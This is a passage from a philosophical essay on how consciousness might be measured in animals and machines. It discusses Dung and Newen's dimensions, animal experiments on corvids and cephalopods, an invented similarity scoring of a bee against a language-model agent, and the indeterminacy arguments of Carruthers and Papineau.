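Dung and Newen do not apply their ten dimensions to artificial systems. When a monkey does something that humans do consciously, our shared biology and evolutionary history make it reasonable to suppose a similar cause. A machine may do the same thing for quite different reasons, so good evidence of consciousness in animals may be poor evidence in machines. Dung and Newen think their list could still be a starting point for describing forms of machine consciousness, if machines can be conscious at all, but the dimensions might have to be coarser and some might have to be new. The awareness profiles in *Just aware enough* avoid much of this difficulty because they compare only capabilities.

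Dung and Newen give similar advice for animals, recommending finer dimensions for comparing similar species and coarser ones for comparing very different species. Profiles of beings less like us therefore include less human detail. This is a sensible way to make comparison possible, but it also means choosing a level of specificity, and the beings whose consciousness is most in doubt are described in the least detail.

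### Whether the grain is another level of specificity

If we already accept that a being is conscious, the choice of grain is fairly harmless. A researcher who says that elephants and humans are level on their best sense does not contradict one who says that elephants are ahead on smell. The monkey's scores in the first section, three out of five and one out of three, do conflict, because both are meant to measure how conscious the monkey is.

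Kaufmann (2024), in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, describes a proposal by the philosopher Kristin Andrews that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and study only the dimensions of their consciousness. The choice of dimensions then could not affect which animals count as conscious. But the assumption takes the place of an answer to the specificity problem for animals, and it does not cover machines. Kaufmann prefers Dung and Newen's approach, which leaves open to evidence both whether an animal is conscious and in what way.

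The specificity problem returns on a smaller scale within each dimension. Birch and colleagues define selfhood as conscious awareness of oneself. On this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that allows for its own movements when it interprets its camera images has selfhood only if it is conscious, so we can exclude it only if we already know that it feels nothing. If we leave out the word "conscious" and define the dimension by what a system can do, the robot qualifies for something like the lowest grade. We would then have to decide how much more of the human kind of self-awareness a system needs.

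The specificity problem also returns when researchers use the dimensions as evidence of consciousness. Dung and Newen count clear evidence that an animal experiences ownership as strong evidence that it is conscious, and one of their tests for ownership is whether the animal can tell its own body from the rest of the world. Birch and colleagues place a very similar ability at the lowest grade of selfhood, which any complex animal that moves around needs. Suppose a crab can tell its own claw from a stone but shows no higher grade of selfhood. A researcher who gives ownership its own dimension could report strong evidence that the crab is conscious. Another who treats ownership as the bottom of a single dimension of selfhood, and looks for a high position on that dimension, will find hardly any evidence in the same result.

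## Testing a species on each dimension

A crab can't tell researchers whether its claw feels like its own, so to place it on any of the dimensions, they have to find a behavior that depends on what it experiences and test for that. Birch and colleagues list 22 experimental methods for their five dimensions. They add that scientists still disagree about what the results imply, and that conclusions are safer when several methods support them.

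### Conscious perception

Perceptual richness concerns only conscious perception, so a test has to separate what an animal consciously sees from what it merely reacts to. People with blindsight can react to stimuli they do not consciously see, and researchers have produced something similar in monkeys by damaging the primary visual cortex. They trained the monkeys to signal whether a stimulus had appeared. When one appeared in the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys signalled that nothing was there, but they could still use information about it when they had to choose between options. Birch and colleagues infer that if damage to a brain region causes blindsight, a healthy animal of that species probably perceives consciously what the region normally processes.

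The method is invasive, and outside mammals researchers would first have to find the region that does the job of the primary visual cortex. It also assumes that the monkey's signal is a report of experience. A robot could have one circuit that lights a lamp when an object appears and another that steers its arm towards objects. If the first circuit were cut, the lamp would stay off while the arm still found the object, yet the robot may never have experienced anything. This is a weak reason for doubt about monkeys, whose brains resemble those of people who tell us that they see nothing, but it would be a much stronger one about an octopus.

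Dung and Newen describe a more recent experiment that leaves the brain intact. Macaques learned to use a cue to find a target. They found it faster when the cue was easy to see, but became slower when the researchers presented the same cue too weakly for conscious perception. Humans show the same reversal between conscious and unconscious processing. If the weak cue were only a fainter version of the visible one, we would expect it to help less, not to slow the monkeys down.

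Trace conditioning is easier to try on distant species. A tone sounds and stops, and about a second later a puff of air hits the animal's eye. If the animal learns the connection, it starts to blink at the tone. The gap matters because conditioning without one can occur in rats with severed spinal cords, where the signals never reach the brain. Browning and Veit (2020) report in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* that people seem unable to learn across the gap when researchers mask the first stimulus from awareness.

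The link to awareness may be narrower than it first appeared. According to Dung and Newen, later evidence suggests that a simple association across a gap can form without conscious experience of the two stimuli, but learning how long the gap lasts does seem to require consciousness. A rabbit that blinks at some point after the tone would then be poor evidence of consciousness, and one that blinks just before the puff arrives would be better.

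*Dimensions of Corvid Consciousness*, by Veit, Browning and colleagues, reviews an experiment that combined behaviour with brain recordings. Nieder and colleagues trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a very faint mark. After a short delay, a cue told the crow how to respond, so it could not prepare the movement in advance. Cells in part of the crows' forebrain fired in two bursts. Nieder and colleagues connect the first with unconscious detection of the mark and the second with conscious perception of it, as in primates. Because of the delay, the second burst can't reflect the crow preparing its movement, but it might instead come from the crow holding its decision in memory until the cue arrives.

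### Trading sweetness against cold

The best-known test of evaluative richness is an experiment on rats. The rats had to enter a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and they tolerated more cold when the solution was sweeter. They were therefore weighing taste against temperature on something like a common scale of value. Experiments on iguanas and hermit crabs have produced similar results.

Birch and colleagues think it matters that the rats combined information from different senses, an ability that scientists often connect with consciousness. But they accept that this ability may not strictly require consciousness. A heating controller can weigh the price of electricity against the temperature of a room, and let the room get colder as the price rises, without feeling any discomfort. So a trade-off is evidence of feeling only if it is sophisticated enough, and nobody has established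 how sophisticated it must be. Researchers also haven't compared the sophistication of different species' trade-offs, so although the rat, the iguana and the hermit crab all make them, the test can't yet rank the three.

### Transfer between the eyes

If an animal has a single perspective, we might expect what it learns with one eye to be available when it uses the other. Researchers test this by training an animal to respond to a stimulus shown to one eye, then showing the same stimulus to the other. In pigeons, the result depends on which part of each eye's visual field is used. Learning can transfer between the two "red fields", the lower frontal regions that guide pecking. Very few pigeons transfer learning between the two "yellow fields", which cover the upper front and the sides, and nobody knows why those few can.

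A failure of transfer shows that information has not travelled from one side to the other in a form that can guide behaviour. It does not by itself show that the pigeon has two perspectives. A person who can sign her name with her right hand may do it badly with her left, but she is still one subject. Successful transfer could also mislead, since two subjects in one head might exchange information.

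Veit and colleagues think that scientists have exaggerated how much birds resemble split-brain patients, because the lower regions of a bird's brain do connect its two sides. They suggest that a bird's experience is partially unified, which might help it to feed with one eye while watching for predators with the other. Some birds sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays awake, which suggests more than one stream of experience. But dolphins and seals do this too, so the conjecture that mammals are more unified than birds may not hold for every mammal.

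### Memory and planning

In the main test of planning, California scrub-jays spent time in two rooms, one that always offered breakfast and one that never did. When they later had food to hide, they hid it in the room without breakfast, as if they expected to be hungry there in the morning. Birch and colleagues regard this kind of spontaneous planning as a promising sign of experience that extends across time.

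The result did not replicate in the Canada jay, another member of the crow family. A more general criticism is that scrub-jays specialize in hiding food, and an animal might plan its food stores without being able to think about the future in other matters.

New Caledonian crows have passed a more demanding test, run by scientists who disagreed about whether animals can think about the future and who registered their plan in advance. The crows learned that a stick, a hook and a stone each worked with a different apparatus. They then saw one apparatus, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and took their chosen object back to the apparatus ten minutes after that. During training, the stick was always the right choice. In the test, the crows saw one of the other two apparatuses, so they had to remember which one it was and ignore the object they most strongly associated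 with food. They succeeded, although using tools is also a speciality of this species.

Cuttlefish can remember whether they saw or smelled an item they came across earlier, and they adjust their search for food accordingly. Psychologists call this source memory. In people, remembering how we learned something often goes with reliving the occasion, so the result suggests conscious recall, but Birch and colleagues say that it is not conclusive. Something can store information about a source without conscious recall, as a photograph file does when it records which camera took the picture.

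Better evidence might come from timing. People take about as long to imagine walking across a room as they do to walk across it. Birch and colleagues argue that if an animal's mental rehearsal of an action lasted as long as the action, it would be strikingly close to human mental time travel. To test this in crows, researchers would first need a way to tell when a crow is rehearsing.

The setting in which researchers observe a species also affects their results. Kaufmann (2021), in *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness*, points out that male orangutans make long calls that indicate their direction of travel up to a day ahead. She argues that a profile based on observing animals in their natural surroundings would very likely differ from one based on laboratory experiments. A laboratory animal that fails to plan may lack the ability, or it may have no reason to plan for what the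 experiment tests.

### The mirror test

In the mirror-mark test, researchers mark an animal in a spot it can see only in a mirror, then watch whether it touches the mark or tries to remove it. A 2019 study used this test on the cleaner wrasse, a small fish. Wrasse that could see a coloured mark on their throats in the mirror were much more likely to scrape their throats than wrasse with transparent marks or no mirror. The transparent marks served as a control because a fish could presumably feel one but not see it.

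Both the result and the test are controversial. Veit and colleagues note that an animal might learn how movements in the mirror correspond to movements of its body and use the mirror as a guide, as people learn to steer a cursor by watching a screen. This would require much less than self-awareness.

Many mammals, including some primates, fail the mirror test. One could conclude that the wrasse has a grade of selfhood that these animals lack, or that the test mostly measures something else, such as how much an animal cares about marks on its body. Dung and Newen accept that the wrasse has basic self-awareness, but suggest that this may feel different for a fish because the rest of its profile is different. That is possible, but it makes the score less useful for comparing species.

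### Profiles of corvids and cephalopods

The table combines these results with others reviewed by Birch and colleagues and by Veit and colleagues. The positions are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the animals are conscious.

| Dimension | Corvids | Cephalopods | What is a guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual richness | High for vision, good for hearing | High for vision, though without colour; taste and touch through the suckers | That the animals are conscious of most of what they detect |
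| Evaluative richness | Fairly high | Unknown | The corvid position, since there are hardly any trade-off experiments |
| Unity | Middling | Lower than corvids | Both positions, which rest largely on anatomy |
| Temporality | High | Fairly high | That they consciously relive the past or imagine the future |
| Selfhood | Middling | Low | Both positions; for cephalopods there is little evidence either way |

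The evidence for corvids' position on the evaluative dimension comes mainly from studies of learning and mood. Several species quickly learn when a signal stops predicting a reward. Ravens were more pessimistic about ambiguous signals, which might or might not mean food, after watching a companion in a bad mood. New Caledonian crows were more optimistic after using tools. The closest study to a trade-off test is a field study in which birds of less dominant species left cover more readily to reach an unguarded carcass. They may have been hungrier and so more willing to take a risk, but the researchers did not control the conditions.

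The evidence that cephalopods feel is that octopuses play, for example by repeatedly squirting away a plastic bottle that the current brings back, and that octopuses and squid have nerve cells that respond to injury. Neither fact shows how many things an octopus considers at once. Cuttlefish provide evidence about unity because they rely mainly on the right eye to adjust the brightness of their camouflage but combine both eyes to judge distance when hunting.

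Temporality is the best-supported position in both columns. Scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago, which lets them recover insects before they rot. Critics replied that the birds' extensive training could have taught them which details to store for the test. Eurasian jays have since passed a memory test about details that had never mattered before, which suggests that they had stored the details anyway. Cuttlefish also remember what, where and when, and they eat less crab if they expect shrimp later.

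Corvids fall in the middle on selfhood because magpies have passed the mirror test and because of how scrub-jays protect their food. Scrub-jays that have stolen from other birds will move their own food after another bird has watched them hide it, but jays that have never stolen do not. The jays that do so wait until the watcher has left, so they cannot be responding to what it is doing. They may be using their own experience of stealing to work out what another bird would do, which is a step towards awareness of oneself as one subject among others.

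Neither column is based on a single species. In the corvid profile, the evidence for planning comes mostly from scrub-jays and New Caledonian crows, the mirror test results from magpies, and the evidence about moods from ravens. Dung and Newen warn that if a high position requires two abilities, and one species has only the first while a related species has only the second, the group can appear to have both when no animal does. Their own rodent profile may have the same problem, since its score for ownership comes from mice that responded to a rubber-tail illusion, while most of its evidence for memory and planning comes from rats.

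The published profiles are as tentative as the table. Birch and colleagues call theirs conjectures, and Veit and colleagues call their answer speculative and give no numbers. Irwin (2024), in *Symbolic representation by a two-dimensional matrix for profiling comparative animal behavior*, complains that nearly all such schemes are theoretical constructs without data. He watched animals, mostly in a zoo and an aquarium, for about 15 minutes at a time, and counted their voluntary movements, their interactions with others and the actions they directed at their own bodies. This avoids guessing where a species falls on each dimension, but the counts are hard to interpret. Of the 12 species he compared, a lobster and an iguana had the most similar patterns, and Irwin himself says the counts do not measure experience.

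### Why a profile needs an answer to the distribution question

One of Birch and colleagues' tests of perceptual richness is whether an animal can tell apart very similar stimuli, such as two shades of green. Dung and Newen consider this ability poor evidence of consciousness. A bee's ability to distinguish the shades counts towards perceptual richness only if the bee consciously sees the colours.

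The same weakness affects every dimension of the profile. If researchers took the test results at face value, a controller that makes trade-offs, a camera that labels its files and a machine that sorts colours would all score above zero. The scores would then fail Lee's test, as the incrementalist's single score did.

Birch and colleagues discuss blindsight and trace conditioning because they recognise the difficulty. Researchers could also combine the tests by using one shade of green, but not the other, to signal a puff of air that comes after a pause. If the bee learned to respond to the right shade with the right timing, they would have some evidence that it was conscious of the difference. This would be better than testing discrimination alone, but it would make every position on the perceptual scale depend on how closely trace conditioning is linked to consciousness in bees.

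Veit and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that corvids are conscious. This is reasonable for crows, because many scientists accept that birds are conscious. The same assumption would not help with bees and crabs, since most people who ask about them want to know whether they have any experience.

### Strong and weak indicators

Dung and Newen divide indicators into strong and weak to separate the question of whether an animal is conscious from the question of what its consciousness is like. On their scheme, a bee's colour vision alone would not make it count as conscious. But this works only if the strong indicators are in fact strong evidence of consciousness.

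One strong group concerns the unity of experience across time. One of its tests is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, which is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 39 for the brown rat and 120 for a species of ground squirrel. This rate measures how finely an animal's vision divides time. A faster rate does not obviously mean that the animal's moments of experience join into a stream, and any animal that responds to flicker has some such rate. Dung and Newen also use tests of memory and illusions of movement, and the evidence for unity has to come from those.

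Memory for what, where and when is a more plausible strong indicator, but the case for it is still indirect. Dung and Newen say that no human experiment that could be repeated with animals shows that this kind of memory requires consciousness. They argue from the fact that human memory for events shares brain areas with imagining the future, which plausibly involves conscious simulation. Human experiments do link trace conditioning to consciousness, and Dung and Newen call it a good test. Yet their scheme classes it with the weak indicators because it belongs to the learning dimension, so a "strong" indicator is not necessarily one with the strongest human evidence.

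Dung and Newen treat clear evidence of one strong indicator as strong evidence of consciousness, and a cuttlefish that remembers what it ate, where and when shows such an indicator. A sceptic might think that an animal could keep such records without experiencing anything, and so count this memory as a weak indicator. It would then be much weaker evidence of consciousness, even though both sides accept the same experimental results. Dung and Newen describe the division between strong and weak indicators as a pragmatic idealisation, and they accept that an animal could show many of the indicators without being conscious. The division stops researchers from inferring consciousness from a high score for richness, but they still have to decide which abilities are strong indicators.

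### Indicators calibrated on humans

You can check a new thermometer against melting ice and boiling water. To check an indicator of consciousness in the same way, we would need some beings that we know are conscious and some that we know are not. Browning and Veit argue that we have only the first, and they call this the indicator validity problem. In place of the second, researchers use unconscious processing in people who are otherwise conscious, such as the response to a masked picture.

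They compare it with looking for the signs of life by studying the difference between living and dead animals. Dead animals decompose and living ones don't, but if we took decomposition as the mark of non-living things, we would have to say that a rock is alive. Unconscious processing in a human brain may be just as poor a guide to a being that was never conscious.

Using human performance on tasks to test other species for consciousness could mislead us in either direction. Even if people can do a task only consciously, another creature might do it without consciousness, in some other way. And a task that people can do unconsciously might still depend on their being conscious at other times. Many drivers have arrived home with no memory of the journey, but they had to learn to drive first, and they learned consciously. A creature that had never been conscious might be unable to acquire the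 habit at all.

This also limits what we can learn by following Birch and colleagues' advice to use many tests at once. If almost every test assumes that unconscious processing in humans resembles processing in a being without consciousness, agreement between the tests does not support that assumption. Browning and Veit want evidence from methods that do not make this assumption. Experiments on rats with severed spinal cords might be one example. If the part of the cord below the cut could learn the exact length of a gap between two stimuli, trace conditioning would be a much less convincing indicator of consciousness. This result would persuade only those who already agreed that a severed cord feels nothing, though most people do agree.

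Even an indicator that works well for humans has to be extended to other beings, and Browning and Veit call this the extrapolation problem. Like Dung and Newen, they think shared biology and evolutionary history justify extending it to animals but not to machines. They add that the justification is weaker for animals more distantly related to us.

Adding evidence about the brain can make an indicator more reliable, but the indicator then applies in fewer cases. When each eye sees a different picture, people see the two pictures alternately, and researchers long treated this binocular rivalry as a strong sign of consciousness. Then an experiment produced rivalry with flicker that the participants could not see. The invisible flicker activated visual areas but not the prefrontal and parietal areas, so Dung and Newen propose that rivalry should count as a strong indicator only together with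 the appropriate brain activity. Crows have no prefrontal cortex like the human one. To decide whether the region that fired twice in Nieder's crows is similar enough, researchers would have to choose how much of the human mechanism to require.

Trace conditioning raises the same choice for machines. A few lines of code can store a tone, wait one second and predict the puff of air, bridging the same gap that seems to require consciousness in humans. Almost nobody would call the program conscious. To exclude it, we would have to require a system to bridge the gap the way a human brain does, and then say which features of the human way matter.

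## Measuring similarity to the human case

A few lines of code that bridge a one-second gap resemble a human in that ability and in hardly anything else. An incrementalist could deal with such programs by comparing whole systems with humans on many features and averaging the results. The program would score close to zero and a chimpanzee fairly close to one. The incrementalist would not need a single test that separates conscious beings from all others, but she would still have to choose which features to compare.

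### A bee and a language-model agent

Suppose she compares a bee with a language-model agent, a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, keeps notes and uses tools such as a search engine. She begins with the simplest version of global workspace theory, which has three features: specialised modules, a limited store that the modules share, and broadcast from the store to the modules. For each feature, a system scores 1 if it fully matches the human case, 0.5 if it partly matches, and 0 if it does not match at all.

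Her colleague thinks this leaves out too much of the human workspace. He adds ignition, activity that continues without new input, report, planning, episodic memory (memory for particular past events), valuation (treating things as good or bad for oneself) and body-centred perception (perceiving the world from one's own moving body). The scores in the table are invented.

| Feature | Agent | Bee |
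| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised modules | 1 | 1 |
| Limited shared store | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broadcast | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the first three | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ignition | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sustained activity | 0 | 1 |
| Report | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Episodic memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valuation | 0 | 1 |
| Body-centred perception | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On the first three features, the agent matches humans perfectly and the bee does not. On all ten, the bee is more similar to humans, because the agent's notes become available without any self-sustaining surge, its activity stops at the end of each step, and it has no body to look after. The two researchers accept the same theory and the same facts about the bee and the agent. Their rankings differ only because they disagree about how much of the human mechanism to include in the comparison.

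Giving the ten features equal weight is also a choice, though it may look neutral. If the researchers count each of the first three features twice, because these are the core of the theory, the agent and the bee tie at 8.5 out of 13. If they count them three times, the agent is ahead again. They can produce the same effect without mentioning weights, because splitting a feature into two parts with the same scores is the same as doubling its weight. If they split the report feature into describing one's surroundings and describing one's own thoughts, and the agent scores 1 on both while the bee scores 0 on both, the two systems tie at 6.5 out of 11.

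Some comparisons hold under any choice of weights. One system's lead over another is the weighted sum of the differences between their scores, so if it scores at least as high on every feature, its lead cannot be negative. On the three-feature list, the agent scores at least as high as the bee on every feature, so no weighting can put the bee ahead. On the ten-feature list, the agent leads on four features (the store, broadcast, report and planning) and the bee leads on another four, so either can be made to come out ahead by putting most of the weight on a feature where it leads.

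So the weights matter only when each system is ahead on at least one feature, and that depends on which features are listed. Adding a feature can end one system's overall lead, but it can't give either system such a lead if each is already ahead on some feature. The researchers could decline to rank the bee and the agent, as we might with Lee's sprinter and marathon runner. But the incrementalist who stopped at three features would see no reason to, because the agent is ahead or level on all three.

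Humans score 1 on every feature of any list because they are the standard. On this kind of measure, nothing can therefore score as more conscious than a human, although Lee's analysis allows that something could be. The warehouse robot that broadcasts to forty subsystems might exceed humans in that respect. An incrementalist measuring similarity to humans should lower the robot's score for this difference, whereas one measuring the amount of broadcasting should raise it.

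### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general criticism in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argued that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we add in what respect. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport might think two suitcases alike because of their shape and colour, while a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their destination and owner.

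Counting all the properties that two things share does not avoid the choice. Suppose any collection of things, however odd, corresponds to a property that all and only its members have. In a world containing only a human, a bee and an agent, the human and the bee share two collections, the pair and the collection of all three. The human and the agent also share two. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) collections, so by this count a bee is no more similar to a human than a teapot is. We get a different answer only if we treat some properties as more important than others.

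An incrementalist can reply that she means similarity in specific respects, which she takes from a theory of consciousness and states explicitly. This meets Goodman's demand and gives the scores in the table a meaning. But workspace theorists describe their mechanism at different levels of detail, so the theory supplies three respects on an abstract description and ten on a detailed one.

Goodman also thought that once we have named the respects in which two things are similar, calling them "similar" adds nothing. The table shows that the bee has a body and a partly shared store and can't report. The average of 0.65 is less informative, since a system with quite different strengths could have the same average. It would be useful if consciousness depended on it, but nothing in global workspace theory implies that it does. If every feature were essential, the researchers ought to multiply the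 scores instead, and both the agent and the bee would get zero, because the agent lacks ignition and the bee can't report.

### Partial workspaces in machines

Even a feature that appears on both lists may have no single correct score. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel asks whether a workspace in a machine would be like ours. According to global workspace theory, a sound that triggers ignition in a human brain becomes available for planning, speech and memory together, because these processes share one workspace.

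Schwitzgebel sees no reason why engineers would have to build machines this way. A robot might send information about its movements to one group of subsystems and information about its conversations to another, with few connections between the groups. He describes the possible result as a patchwork of partial availabilities. Snails and octopuses already divide their processing among several loosely connected nerve centres.

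Suppose a robot has six subsystems, and each piece of information reaches three of them. We could score its broadcast at 0.5, the average share of subsystems reached. We could also score it at 0, because nothing reaches the whole system, or treat the robot as two small systems, each with a complete workspace and a score of 1. To choose between these, we have to say what "global" means in global workspace theory. Studying humans won't help much if information in their workspaces always reaches every subsystem.

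The same goes for ignition. Schwitzgebel suggests that a machine could have half-ignitions, in which information spreads further than it does when a person misses a stimulus, but not as far as when she sees one. He thinks these might be borderline cases of consciousness. There might even be systems that share just enough information to make it unclear whether they have a workspace. A score of 0.5 for ignition could mean that a system has half-ignitions, that it ignites fully on half of the occasions when a human would, or that a researcher doesn't know whether it ignites. The bee's 0.5 for ignition is most naturally read in the last way, and averaging it with the other scores treats a lack of evidence as half a match.

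Partial connections also make it harder to say what the score applies to. Schwitzgebel imagines sitting on a wet park bench, seeing trees, feeling the damp and remembering when the trees were smaller. Normally these three experiences are parts of a single larger experience. In a machine whose workspaces overlapped, the sight of the trees might be joined to the feeling of damp, and the feeling of damp to the memory, but the sight not joined to the memory. It would then be unclear whether we should score one subject or two.

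He believes most other theories of consciousness allow these possibilities at least as easily. Integrated information theory is an exception, because its axioms require sharp boundaries. He also wonders whether human experience is less unified than it seems, since introspection and memory may impose unity afterwards. If so, the score of 1 that we give humans for broadcast is an idealisation.

### Carruthers's argument

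Carruthers thinks there is no fact about whether the incrementalist's list or her colleague's is right, though the two of them might expect that one is, even if nobody can yet say which. He gave his reasons in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, published on The Brains Blog in January 2020.

He accepts a version of global workspace theory on which a perception or feeling is conscious when the brain has broadcast its fine detail, such as the exact shade of a tomato. He thinks this raises no difficulty for healthy adults because he takes ignition to be all-or-none, though the evidence for that is more mixed than he suggests. Other animals do raise a difficulty, because the systems that receive the broadcast resemble ours more in some respects than in others, and those respects differ between animals.

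Carruthers argues that we can't avoid the problem by ignoring the receiving systems and calling any state with such fine detail conscious, because the standard examples of unconscious perception have it too. The visual system processes masked pictures in detail, and the part of it that guides our hands also processes detail without our awareness. In humans, the difference depends on which systems the detail is available to, including those for report, reflective thought and thinking about our own minds. Some animals have simple forms of some of these systems and lack the others.

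Carruthers then considers how we acquire the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Each of us attends to her own experiences, such as an ache or the taste of coffee, and forms the idea of states like these. Our use of this idea settles what to say about states that are just like ours, or not like ours at all, but not how similar a state must be to count as conscious. We could pick a degree of resemblance and call everything above it conscious, but Carruthers says this would be a stipulation, not a discovery.

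The invented scores show how much would depend on the stipulation.

| Similarity needed to count as conscious | Three features | Ten features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 0.6 | Agent and bee | Bee only |
| At least 0.7 | Agent only | Neither |

We can get whichever verdict we like by choosing among the four combinations of list and cut-off. If one combination were correct, something about our concept or about the world would have to make it correct. Carruthers has argued that our concept doesn't. He thinks the world doesn't either, because consciousness is nothing more than broadcast content of the human kind, with no extra property that some animals have and others lack. On his view, if we knew everything about a honeybee's nervous system, including how it represents its surroundings and exactly how it resembles and differs from ours, we would know everything about the bee's mind. We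 could still ask whether the bee is conscious, but there would be no further fact to discover.

Carruthers has a second argument, which Birch (2022) explains with an analogy. Someone often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood", and where she lives the remark fits all and only the places with both little poverty and few guns. In another country, some places have one without the other. To find out which she meant, we could take her there and see what she says about each neighbourhood. The equivalent test for consciousness would be to give her the bee's states from the inside and ask whether they were like her own. Carruthers holds that there is no truth about what she would say, so her dispositions can't settle the matter either.

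Carruthers's premise that it makes no sense to speak of degrees of phenomenal consciousness is open to an easy objection. He supports it with examples such as making out a vague shape in the mist, where there is definitely something it is like to see the shape. Lee would accept the example but reject the conclusion, since a feather definitely has mass even though mass comes in degrees. But the rest of Carruthers's argument still applies, because if an incrementalist says that the bee has less consciousness than we do, he can ask which property it has less of.

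### Whale oil

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, David Papineau reaches a similar conclusion by considering what scientists could find out. They look for a physical property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they are not. Papineau allows that this method can rule out many candidates. For example, people who have taken morphine sometimes say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, so whatever makes us agitated by pain is not the pain itself. But several properties will always pass the test. If a certain pattern of activity in carbon-based cells accompanies pain in every human, so does the abstract structure of that pattern.

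Finding a being with the structure but not the cells would not tell us whether pain is the structure or the cellular activity. Papineau imagines a silicon double of a human. If we prick it with a pin, it will say "I am in pain", because it has the structure that produces our own reports. We could predict this without knowing whether it feels pain, and to know whether to believe it, we would already need to know which of the two pain is.

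We can trust other people's reports only because their brains are like ours. Papineau imagines that the cells responsible for pain differ between men and women but perform the same computation. Women could then accept what other women said about pain, but they could not be sure that men meant the same thing by the word.

He warns that our failure to find an answer doesn't show that there isn't one, but he does not conclude that the double's pain is a fact hidden from us. His reason is that a concept such as pain refers to whatever we reliably apply it to. In humans the structure and the cellular activity always occur together, so nothing could have attached the concept to one and not the other.

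He uses the whale-oil example, taken from Ned Block, to illustrate this point. In the story, Inuit communities had a word for the oil they got from whales. Traders then introduced a petroleum product that looked the same and had the same uses. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything that looked and worked that way, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. Earlier use of the word left the question open because nobody had needed to decide. Someone who knew all about the chemistry and uses of the new oil and still wondered whether it was *really* whale oil would be imagining a property that isn't there.

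Papineau thinks we do the same when we know all about the silicon double and still wonder whether it is really in pain. The cases seem different because we naturally think of pain as separate from any physical or structural property, and if it were, there would have to be a fact about whether the double has it. He believes this impression is an illusion that arises because we think about experiences by having or imagining them.

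He expects readers to object that consciousness, like a light, is either on or off. In reply, he distinguishes the double's state from our word for it. The double is in a definite state, but it is vague whether that state is similar enough to ours to count as "conscious". Cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones all exist in their own ways, and he doubts that the phrase "something it is like" sharply divides them. Some readers will think he has missed the point, because a being's state either includes feeling or does not. The reply works only for those who already doubt that feeling is a further ingredient.

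Papineau holds that it is indeterminate whether "consciousness" refers to a structure or to the cells that realise it. Birch develops this version of indeterminacy, in which the candidates are a functional property that insects and robots might share and a neural property that only mammals have. He explains why it is so hard to determine which one the word refers to. People who know little about arthritis can rely on doctors to fix what "arthritis" refers to, but textbooks explain consciousness by referring us back to our own experience. Materialists of Papineau's kind also have to reject many of our ordinary beliefs about consciousness, such as that it is non-physical, so those beliefs can't do much to pick out the right property.

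Carruthers is more concerned with the choice between two functional properties, having some kind of global workspace and having one with the same specific architecture as the human one. Birch notes that this resembles Shevlin's specificity problem. It is also the choice between the three-feature list and the ten-feature list. Both versions involve kind indeterminacy, and giving the bee or the agent more of what it already has will not remove it.

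### Replies

Eric Thomson, commenting on Carruthers's post, objects that cats may be conscious even if our concepts give us no way to establish it. He imagines alien scientists with no idea of subjective experience who study cats for a long time. If cats have experiences, a complete theory should let the aliens discover this. Carruthers answers that the theory omits something only if experience is a property beyond everything that can be described from outside. Thomson is also a physicalist and doesn't claim that there is such a property. He thinks that experiences are real, and that a theory is incomplete if it leaves open which creatures have them. Dualists do believe in an extra property. Their word "consciousness" picks it out, so they face no indeterminacy of this kind, but they still have to find out which creatures have the property. Block also thinks that there is a fact about whether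 consciousness is functional or neural, but that we cannot know it.

Nicholas Shea offers a reply that needs no extra property. According to Birch, Shea proposes that a concept refers to whatever explains the successful predictions we make with it. Suppose the woman who talks about "that sort of neighbourhood" correctly predicts that the litter there will soon be gone. If low poverty explains the clean streets and the shortage of guns does not, she was talking about low poverty. We make similar predictions about consciousness. If I consciously see a face, I will probably be able to remember seeing it, but if I see it unconsciously, I almost certainly won't. People can usually imagine colours if they have consciously experienced them, and can't if they never have.

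Birch thinks this fails to separate the functional property from the neural one. We can explain the link between consciousness and memory in terms of a workspace and a memory system, or in terms of the cells that make them up, and the two explanations support each other. To favour one explanation, we would need successful predictions about insects or robots, but we could count a prediction as successful only if we had already decided that the insects or robots were conscious.

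But he suggests, in a footnote, that Shea's idea may work for the choice that worries Carruthers. There is plausibly a description of the workspace that includes just enough human architecture to explain the links with memory and imagination. Of these replies, this is the most promising answer to the specificity problem, because it gives a reason to include or exclude a feature that doesn't depend on which animals we would like to count as conscious. If people remember what they consciously see because a limited store broadcasts it to their memory systems, then the store and the broadcast belong in the description. Ignition also belongs if only self-sustaining activity lasts long enough to leave a memory. Body-centred perception does not belong if it contributes nothing to the explanation.

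The list would still depend on which predictions we start from. People can usually describe what they consciously see, and if this is one of the regularities to explain, the systems for report go back on the list and the bee counts as less similar to us. Leaving report out because it seems incidental to consciousness would rely on a view about what consciousness essentially is. We can use Shea's proposal to choose which features belong in the description of the mechanism, but not to decide what to conclude about a bee that has half of them.

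A further objection is that Carruthers's conclusion applies to too many beings. SelfAwarePatterns raised the cases of people who cannot understand or produce language after a brain injury, or who have lost the ability to reflect on their own minds. We regard these people as conscious if they show any awareness of their surroundings. Carruthers replied that what we tend to think is not evidence, since some people are equally sure that plants are conscious. He accepts that there is no fact of the matter about infants, young children and some adults with brain damage.

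Carruthers is consistent here, but many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of his premises. Ordinary signs of consciousness also give little help with infants and brain-damaged patients. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, point out that verbal report and intentional control of behaviour are hard to apply to these groups, and that these signs may not be valid even where we can apply them.

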